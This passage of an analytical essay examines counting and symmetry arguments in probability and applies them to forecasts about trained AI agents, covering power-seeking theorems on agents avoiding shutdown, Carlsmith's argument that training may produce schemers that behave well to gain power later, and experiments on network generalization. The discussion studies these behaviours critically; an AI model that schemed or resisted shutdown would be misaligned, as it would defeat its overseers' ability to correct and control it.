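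Goals that depend on features carry a more practical risk. Suppose an agent's reward is a weighted sum of how much money and how many paperclips exist. A forecaster might argue that the choice of features is arbitrary, since "money plus five times paperclips" is as good a feature as money. This reasoning implies symmetry under every invertible mixture of the features, which is the same group as in the covariance problem. It is safe to assume symmetry only under swapping the two weights, because that group is finite, or under rotating them, because the rotation group is compact.

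### Two Bayesians who disagree

The third failure concerns *improper* priors, which have infinite total weight, such as the flat prior for shifts of the line. In 1973 Dawid, Stone and Zidek showed that improper priors can lead to contradictions in routine problems, now called the *marginalization paradox*. Their reply to two critics, *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, returns to a simple case.

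An uncalibrated instrument gives two independent, exponentially distributed measurements, X and Y. X has mean 1/(θφ) and Y has mean 1/φ, so θ is the mean of Y divided by the mean of X, and φ depends on the instrument's unknown scale. We only want to know θ. The ratio Z = Y/X has density θ/(θ + z)², which doesn't involve φ.

Two statisticians, B₁ and B₂, share a proper prior π(θ). B₁ uses both measurements and gives φ a flat prior from zero to infinity. Bayes' rule then leads to

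π(θ) · θ/(θ + z)³, up to a constant.

B₁'s answer depends on the data only through z, so B₁ should be able to throw away X and Y and keep the ratio. But B₂, who looked only at the ratio from the start, gets

π(θ) · θ/(θ + z)², up to a constant.

Suppose θ is either 1 or 3, with equal prior probability, and the ratio comes out as 1. B₁ then gives θ = 1 a probability of 73%, and B₂ gives it 57%. No change to π(θ) can reconcile them, because the extra factor 1/(θ + z) depends on the data.

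B₁ is the one making the mistake. In this example, B₁ gives θ = 1 a higher probability than B₂ does for every possible ratio. Over many problems in which θ is 1 half the time, B₂'s probabilities for θ = 1 average 50% and B₁'s average about 61%. Stone and colleagues offer to accept large numbers of bets at B₁'s odds because they expect not to lose money.

If B₁ replaces the flat prior with a weight of 1/φ, the right Haar prior for changes of scale, the extra factor disappears and the two agree.

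### What the replies establish

Jaynes disputed this conclusion for decades. In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), he argues that we should do every calculation on finite quantities and take the limit last. He blames the paradox on notation that hides a difference in prior information between B₁ and B₂, who ought to disagree if they start from different information.

Wallstrom (2003), in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, agrees with Jaynes that the trouble comes from treating infinity as a finished quantity, but doesn't think that differing prior information explains it. He traces it to the step where B₁ discards everything but the ratio. This step cancels a factor from the top and bottom of a fraction, which is valid with a proper prior because the factor is finite, but not with an improper prior, where it is infinite.

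Stone and colleagues agree that an improper prior is at best an approximation, and they test what it approximates. Suppose φ has a proper exponential prior with rate λ, which becomes flatter as λ shrinks. The posterior is then proportional to

π(θ) · θ/[λ + x(θ + z)]³.

If we hold the data fixed and let λ go to zero, we get B₁'s answer. But a smaller λ also makes φ larger and X smaller. The distribution of X/λ doesn't depend on λ, so the λ in the bracket never becomes negligible for the data that would actually turn up. B₁'s answer is therefore not a good approximation for anyone who holds one of these priors.

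Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, concludes that the dispute depends on how the limit is defined. Jaynes held the data fixed while widening the prior, whereas Stone required the approximation to be good on average over the data that each prior predicts. Wallstrom shows that the paradox disappears under Stone's definition. But Stone proved that, in problems with a symmetry group, such limits exist only for the right Haar prior and only if the group is amenable. They exist for shifts and changes of scale, which explains why improper priors cause no trouble in simple problems.

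### Strong inconsistency

Stone also found a worse contradiction. Suppose a ticket pays a bounded amount that depends on the data and on something still unknown. An inference is *strongly inconsistent* if, for some such ticket, the value it assigns after seeing the data is always lower, by at least some fixed amount, than the ticket's expected value under every possible state of the world. Eaton and Freedman prove in *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors* that, in prediction problems, an inference is strongly inconsistent exactly when it allows a *Dutch book*, a system of bets that gives the bettor a positive expected profit whatever the state of the world.

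Eaton and George write that "too much invariance yields incoherence." Their main example is the covariance problem again, with the prior that is invariant under all invertible matrices. Two quantities are observed together twice, and the problem is to predict whether the first quantity's third value will exceed, in absolute value, the square root of the sum of the squares of its first two values. The true probability is 29% for every covariance matrix, but someone who uses the invariant prior will say 50%, whatever the data.

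Eaton and Sudderth proved, under certain assumptions, that every invariant method of predicting new data except the one derived from the right Haar prior is strongly inconsistent. The covariance example shows that even this prior can fail if the group isn't amenable.

A second example needs only a four-sided die with faces a, b and their inverses, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹. Druilhet (2017), in *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments*, analyses a version that Stone devised. Someone rolls the die an unknown number of times and writes down the results, but whenever a symbol lands next to its inverse, they erase both. The record so far, θ, stays hidden. After one more roll, we see the new record x and have to guess whether the last roll made it longer or shorter.

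Whatever θ is, the last roll makes it longer with probability at least 3/4, since at most one face in four can cancel its last symbol. Under a flat prior on all possible records, if x isn't empty, there are four equally likely possibilities for θ. It could be x without its last symbol, or x with any one of three symbols added. The roll lengthened the record only in the first case, so the probability that it did is 1/4. If x is empty, that probability is 0.

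Druilhet traces the contradiction to the flat prior. Each extra symbol triples the number of records, so a prior that is flat on records puts more weight on longer lengths, with length 11 getting nine times the weight of length 9. If we instead make all lengths equally likely, and all records of the same length equally likely, the probability that the last roll lengthened x becomes 3/4 for any x with at least two symbols. This prior is also improper, but it removes the contradiction.

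Jaynes replies that the contradiction can't arise for any finite number of rolls. He also argues that the two probabilities come from different priors, one uniform over sequences of rolls and the other uniform over records. These priors weight records very differently, because after 40 rolls a particular record of length 20 corresponds to about 10¹⁴ sequences, and a record of length 40 to just one.

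Druilhet's calculation with a finite limit supports Jaynes on the first point. Suppose all records up to some large length M are equally likely. The longest visible records, of length M or M + 1, turn up about two-thirds of the time, and in those cases the last roll certainly lengthened the record. For other non-empty records, the probability that it did is still 1/4. The average is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 3/4, so there is no contradiction. But someone who sets M far above any length they expect will still answer 1/4 for every record they expect to see.

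### Detailed and coarse histories of an agent

With finitely many states and a proper prior over reward functions, a forecaster can't reach either contradiction. The overall probability of an event is then a weighted average of its probabilities given the data, and also of its probabilities given the agent's goal, so one set can't lie entirely above the other. This result covers a prior that draws each state's reward uniformly between 0 and 1, but not one that treats all real-valued reward functions as equally likely, because that prior is improper.

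On this reasoning, agent forecasts do inherit the cause that Druilhet identified. Consider, for example, an agent that can press one of three buttons at each step or switch itself off, and must switch off after at most ten presses. Its goal is to bring about one favourite history. There are 3^k histories with exactly k presses, and 88,573 in all.

| What the forecaster treats as equally likely | Agent switches off within five presses | Agent makes all ten presses |
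|---|---|---|
| Every history | 0.4% | 67% |
| Every number of presses, then every history with that number | 55% | 9% |

Both priors are proper and symmetric across the three buttons. They give different answers because the number of histories triples with every press, just like the number of records in Stone's example. Raising the limit on presses from 10 to 20 lowers the probability of switching off within five presses to below one in ten million under the first prior, and to 29% under the second. As the limit grows further, both probabilities tend to zero, so the claim that "almost every goal keeps the agent running" may depend more on the limit than on the agent.

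A forecaster who sticks to either prior is consistent, though possibly wrong. A forecaster who switches between them is inconsistent and would sell a ticket paying one dollar on an early switch-off for a cent when thinking about histories, then buy it back for fifty cents when thinking about the number of presses, losing 49 cents. Jaynes's reply fits this case better than it fitted B₁ and B₂, because the two priors express different information about where the agent's favourite history comes from.

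## What the argument can say about trained neural networks

In the examples so far, the forecaster chose the prior over goals, but with a neural network, training determines which goals are likely. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Developers usually start with random weights and change them in many small steps, each in the direction that most improves performance on a batch of examples. This method, called *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), makes many goals unlikely because an agent that pursued them would have performed badly. A symmetry argument can still apply to the remaining goals if training treats them alike.

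### Goals that fit the training record

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) divide the states of a finite MDP into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's action in each visited state is the best available. They assume the agent learns a goal from this set, and that goal may differ from the reward function its trainers used.

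One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the goals consistent with the agent's rewards include both reaching the coin and reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

The theorem concerns an agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down for good. All rewards are zero or more. The shutdown state pays its reward r_off only once, while the agent can keep returning to some other state s and collect r_s each time. Let V be the discounted number of visits it can make to s. If shutting down is optimal, then

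r_off ≥ V · r_s.

When V is greater than 1, r_off must be larger than r_s, unless both are zero. If we swap the two rewards, returning to s is worth V · r_off and shutting down is worth only r_s, so shutting down is no longer optimal. Neither state appeared in training, so Krakovna and Kramar reason that the goal with swapped rewards still fits the training record.

With n such states to swap with, the agent is n-fold retargetable away from shutdown. Ignoring ties, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the elements in every orbit, which is 90% for nine states. Patient agents have more states to swap with. For example, if a room takes ten steps to reach and the agent can then stay there, its V is above 1 only if γ is above about 0.82.

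For the claim about the training record, the theorem assumes that the agent can't get from the new situation back to its training states, but the proof also requires that it can't get from those states to the new situation. Suppose the agent always turned left at a junction in training and never saw the room on the right. A permutation that puts a large reward in that room makes turning left a mistake, so the permuted goal is no longer in the set. CoinRun meets both conditions because an agent can't walk from one level into another.

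The assumption that rewards are never negative also matters. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can either shut down or enter a room and stay there forever. The room's reward counts ten times and the shutdown reward once. If both rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, staying is optimal with probability 95%. If both are uniform between −1 and 0, the probability is 5%, because shutting down ends the negative rewards. In the eight-state environment, the agent kept receiving Off's reward at every step, so subtracting 1 from every reward would have made no difference.

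### What a uniform draw implies

To turn a claim about most goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the set. This requires an upper limit on rewards, since the set otherwise has infinite volume. When the new states are cut off from the training states, a uniform draw makes their rewards independent of everything the agent learned, which in effect means assuming that the agent doesn't generalize at all.

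CoinRun is evidence against this assumption. The training-compatible set also contains goals that reward arbitrary places in the new levels, and these vastly outnumber the goals about coins and ends of levels. An agent with a goal drawn uniformly from the set would almost certainly head for some arbitrary place when the coin moved. The real agent instead ran competently to the end of the level, so it had carried over a preference from training.

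The theorem also has little bearing on systems that encountered shutdown in training. For these systems, shutdown is one of the visited states, so swapping its reward may change which actions were best in training. A developer could still worry about a kind of shutdown the agent has not seen. But whether the agent treats it like the familiar kind depends on how the network generalizes, and using a uniform draw assumes in advance how it will generalize.

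Krakovna and Kramar call their assumptions simplifying and want future work to investigate how likely they are to hold. The theorem shows that good behaviour in training is logically compatible with avoiding shutdown later, but the 90% figure depends on the uniform draw.

### Reward as a training signal

Another assumption on their list is that the agent learns a goal at all. Turner, whose theorems they extend, argued in 2022 that a trained agent need not pursue its reward. In one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, the change to the weights after an action is

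change in weights = α · R · ∇ log π(action).

Here α is the step size, R is the reward that followed the action, and the last factor is the direction that most increases the action's log probability. A reward of 2 produces twice the change of a reward of 1, and a negative reward makes the action less probable. The formula does not require the network to represent R or to aim at it.

In CoinRun, running to the right came before the reward, so training made it more probable. An agent that learned to run right and one that learned to look for coins would have earned the same rewards, and training would have corrected neither.

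The 2021 theorems apply less directly to real training because they permute the function that the agent maximizes, whereas a developer can permute only the reward signal that adjusts the weights. The effect of permuting that signal depends on what the agent tried during training, because a reward can't reinforce an action the agent never took, as DQN's failure in Montezuma's Revenge showed.

Turner has since called one of his posts about the theorems correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment. In 2024 he described his two papers on power-seeking as irrelevant counting arguments. He still worries about AI, but more about people who deliberately build autonomous agents and give them large projects. The proofs are still valid under his revised view. A trained network may still pursue some goal consistently, but finding out whether it does requires studying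 the network, because the reward function alone doesn't show this.

### Counting schemers

The best-known counting argument about trained networks concerns *scheming*. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Such a model would be hard to detect because it would have a reason to behave well during testing.

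Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. An honest model needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as collecting gold coins or earning the reward itself. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether its goal is to make paperclips or staples, it collects coins now so that it can pursue that goal later. More of the possible high-scoring models are therefore schemers than honest models, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the *strict counting argument*.

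We can restate this using a group that permutes final goals. Swapping paperclips with staples turns one schemer into another that behaves identically in training, but swapping coins with staples in an honest model ruins its score. The schemers therefore form a large orbit within the set of high-scoring models, while most permutations move an honest model out of that set.

But no permutation of goals turns an honest model into a schemer, because the two also differ in how they pursue their goals. Even if training were perfectly symmetric between final goals, a schemer would be as likely to want paperclips as staples, but the total probability of schemers would still be undetermined. In the Pac-Man example, a swap connected goals that favour death with goals that favour survival, but no such swap connects honest models with schemers.

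Carlsmith raises a similar doubt with an analogy. Suppose a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we want to guess where Bob ate. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants may not matter much. Similarly, the strict argument assumes that SGD is equally likely to select any individual high-scoring model, but SGD may favour one class of models.

He also uses a made-up ratio to show that schemer-like goals could vastly outnumber other goals without being a likely result of training. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of SGD could cut the candidates by at least half, a hundred steps would be enough to offset the imbalance. A large training run may take more than a million steps.

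He gives more weight to a *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a strong reason to think that training avoids it. He admits that this argument is informal and lacks a principled basis. He also sees a disadvantage to scheming, which requires extra reasoning that an honest model can skip. He estimates an overall chance of about 25% that a model will scheme if it is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, and understands that it is in training, and if developers use standard methods on varied long-term tasks. He says this number is based on intuition.

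### The same argument for overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false. A network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalize, so by this argument we should expect SGD to produce a network that overfits.

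One example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every problem. The network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments give the right answer to all 992, and the share of these that also get at least half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet trained networks generalize to new problems.

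This is a group argument too. Changing the answers to problems outside the training set doesn't change the training score. If all such changes were equally likely, a trained network would get only one new problem in 19,999 right. Drawing uniformly from the training-compatible goal set is the same mistake, made about rewards instead of sums.

Networks generalize even though they are able to fit their training data without doing so. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks got nearly all their training examples right and did about as well as chance on new ones. Their weights were often close to those of normally trained networks. In one plot, SGD passed many poisoned networks and ended at a network with 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

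Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference. They argue that coins and dice obey it because people make them that way. They also consider a narrower version from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply the principle only to variables that explain the others. Under this version, the argument about scheming might hold if a network had a separate "goal slot" that explained its behaviour. They think such a slot is unlikely, since training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules. In their view, a goal is a way of summarizing patterns of behaviour. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

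The parallel refutes any argument that treats all functions with the same training score as equally likely. It doesn't support a figure as low as 0.1%, because removing a bad reason to expect scheming is not evidence that training avoids it. Belrose and Pope rely on separate claims for that figure, about the inductive bias of networks, such as a tendency to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. They describe these claims only briefly.

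### Replies and the dispute up to 2026

Carlsmith replied with another story about Bob. Suppose the city has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that Bob went golfing. Counting venues would have misled us about his choice of leisure activity, but that tells us little about which restaurant he chose. Similarly, the fact that SGD avoids overfitting counts against scheming only if we can name a property that SGD favours and schemers lack. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but some people argue that schemers can have simpler goals than honest models.

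Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted implementations, because a simple function has many more of them than a complicated one. Suppose all programs are 20 bits long. A function that takes 5 bits to describe leaves 15 bits free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 of the roughly one million programs compute it. A function that takes 15 bits has only 32 programs.

Now suppose the simple function is the true one, and we see 10 bits of training data that programs for other functions match only by luck. About 992 of those other programs match the data, so 97% of the remaining programs compute the simple function, and this count predicts that learning works.

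Unlike these other programs, a schemer doesn't depend on luck. One commenter on the essay argued that every goal is compatible with good training performance, because an agent that schemes can give the right answers whatever its goal is. More training data of the same kind would then do little to rule schemers out. This is the best reply to the overfitting parallel, but it applies only to a model that can already work out what its trainers want and plan around it. The commenter doubted that this description fit the best language models at the time, and was sure it didn't fit the agents in CoinRun.

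Another commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity sets the weights. Counting losing lottery tickets shows how likely a ticket is to lose because every ticket has the same chance. The commenter also pointed out that moving the coin in a couple of percent of CoinRun's training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin. Many strange rules would have fitted these levels equally well, but the agent learned the intended one.

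In May 2026, a new exchange on the same forum compared counting goals to Bertrand's chords. One side argued that a share of all possible goals means little until someone specifies how training selects among them. The other replied that friendly goals have a tiny share under almost any method of selection. The first side answered that hardly any of the possible genomes for creatures at least as clever as a mouse would produce legs, yet selection can produce legs fairly easily.

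By then, the two sides agreed on more than their rhetoric suggests. Hubinger and Turner both reject counts of functions, and Carlsmith says he would focus less on counting if there were good evidence about what SGD favours. Their remaining disagreement is largely about inductive bias, which researchers can measure.

### A symmetry that networks do have

Consider a network with one layer of h *hidden units*, each of which computes an intermediate result:

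f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x) + … + a_hσ(w_hx)

The w's and a's are weights, and σ is a fixed function such as σ(z) = max(0, z). If we reorder the units and move each unit's weights with it, the terms of the sum change places and f stays the same. The h units can be ordered in h! ways, so the orbit has h! weight settings that compute the same function, or fewer if some units are identical. For 64 units, h! is about 10⁸⁹.

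A tiny network shows how counting weights differs from counting functions. Let there be two units, let each w be 1 or −1, and let each a be −1, 0 or 1. There are 36 weight settings but only 13 different functions:

| Function | Number of such functions | Weight settings for each |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 1 | 8 |
| Slope ±1 on one side of x = 0, flat on the other | 4 | 4 |
| Slope ±1 on both sides | 4 | 2 |
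| Slope ±2 on one side, flat on the other | 4 | 1 |

The zero function has probability 1/13, or 8%, if all functions are equally likely, and 8/36, or 22%, if all weight settings are equally likely instead. The same change lowers the combined probability of the steepest functions from 31% to 11%.

Reordering explains the 2 in the third row. In the fourth row both units are identical, so swapping them gives the same setting. The zero function has eight settings for other reasons. A unit with a = 0 has no effect whatever its w is, and two active units can cancel each other out. These redundancies give the simplest functions their advantage here. In a large network with continuous weights, almost every setting has h! orderings, so this factor cancels when we compare two functions.

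Ordinary training respects this symmetry. If developers draw the initial weights of all units independently from the same distribution and apply the same training rule to each unit, every ordering of the final units is equally likely. The permutation-invariant distribution therefore follows from how people build the system. But it can't predict behaviour, because all members of the orbit behave identically. A forecast about shutdown needs a symmetry between networks that behave differently, which reordering units doesn't provide.

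### What random weights and SGD find

Researchers can separate the effect of the count of weight settings from the effect of SGD by drawing weights at random until a network fits its training data, a method called *guess and check*. If this method generalizes as well as SGD, the count explains most of the success of learning. The *volume hypothesis* is the claim that the count does explain most of it, and is so named because good solutions would fill most of the volume of weights that fit the training data.

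In 2022, Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check generalized about as well as gradient descent. In 2024, Peleg and Hein found problems with that experiment, and guess and check did worse in their own tests. But random guessing is so slow that they could use at most 32 training examples. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method from molecular physics to test larger training sets, and that their results mostly supported the volume hypothesis.

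To reconcile these results, Pakman and colleagues studied small image classifiers whose weights can only be 1 or −1. Their smallest network has about 76,000 weights, too many for guess and check, so they used a random walk that changes a few weights at a time. The more often the walk has visited a combination of training and test accuracy, the less likely it becomes to enter that combination again. They used the adjustments needed to spread the visits evenly to estimate how many weight settings have each combination.

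The table gives the smallest network's accuracy on new images. The random column shows the most common accuracy among weight settings that get every training image right.

| Data and number of training images | Random weights | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| Handwritten digits, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| Handwritten digits, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Clothing, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
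| Clothing, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Clothing, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

There are ten categories, so a count that treats all functions as equally likely predicts 10% in every row. Counting weight settings predicts 75% for 600 digits, which is much closer to the 88.5% that gradient descent achieves. For these networks, the overfitting argument fails mostly because it counts functions instead of weight settings. The rest of its error comes from gradient descent finding better solutions than the typical one.

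The gap generally shrinks with more data. For the digits, it fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points, but for a deeper network on the same digits, it fell from 25.7 to 8.3 points and then rose to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues stress that their networks differ from typical ones and that they aren't trying to model large-scale training.

How well a random draw from the weights that fit the data generalizes also depends on the network's architecture. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study *matrix factorization*, in which a product of adjustable matrices must reconstruct an unknown table of numbers from a few measurements. They prove, for a range of settings, that guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. In another setting, they prove that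 it improves with the number of matrices until it is perfect. In their experiments, gradient descent generalized well throughout.

For larger networks, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how much of the initial distribution lies in a region around a trained network where its behaviour hardly changes. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, the estimate is one in 10^360,000,000. This leaves out the reorderings, which lie elsewhere in weight space, but including them would barely change the exponent, because a layer of 1,000 units has only about 10^2,568 orderings.

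In an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose found that a poisoned network had a smaller region around it than a normal one. This fits the idea that networks that generalize badly occupy less volume. But the researchers don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes, and they say more research is needed to confirm any specific version of the volume hypothesis.

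All these measurements concern prediction or classification, mostly on new examples similar to the training data. They don't show what share of weight space contains networks that would resist shutdown, or whether SGD favours such networks. In principle, researchers could use the random walk to estimate that share for a small agent by recording how often the agent shuts down instead of measuring its test accuracy.

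### Testing an orbit-level forecast

An orbit-level tendency describes a family of agents, so testing for one requires training many agents on systematically permuted objectives. Suppose a small environment has four final states, one of which is shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to those states. We could train 50 networks on each assignment, 1,200 in all, using different random starting weights but the same architecture, algorithm and amount of training.

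If the training method is 3-fold retargetable away from shutdown, at most 6 of the 24 assignments should produce networks that shut down more often than not. If more than 6 do, the method is not 3-fold retargetable. If none do, the forecast still holds, but we should check the six assignments that give shutdown the highest reward. Networks that stay on even there either don't respond to the reward or fail to find the shutdown state, so the permutations don't explain their behavior.

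This experiment would test how training responds to rewards, but not which rewards developers choose, and the n/K bound depends on that choice too.

A different experiment would test the assumption that training picks uniformly among the goals compatible with it. Researchers would train all the networks on the same rewards without exposing them to shutdown, then test them in a new environment with one shutdown state and nine other states where they can stay. If the assumption holds, no more than about 10% of the networks should shut down. Researchers could also swap the appearance of the shutdown state with that of another state. If the networks' choices follow the appearance, something they learned earlier has broken the symmetry.

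Testing one finished model with many prompts is easier than training many models, but it provides weaker evidence about what training tends to produce. The prompts change the model's instructions but not its weights or any goals that training put into them. Testing with a thousand prompts can measure that model's behaviour precisely, but it still samples only one of the models that training could have produced.

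A standard formula for clustered data shows how much this matters. If m answers come from one model, and any two answers from the same model have correlation ρ across the family of models, they are worth about

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

answers from separately trained models. For m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, that is about two. Even with ρ = 0.1, it is only about ten.
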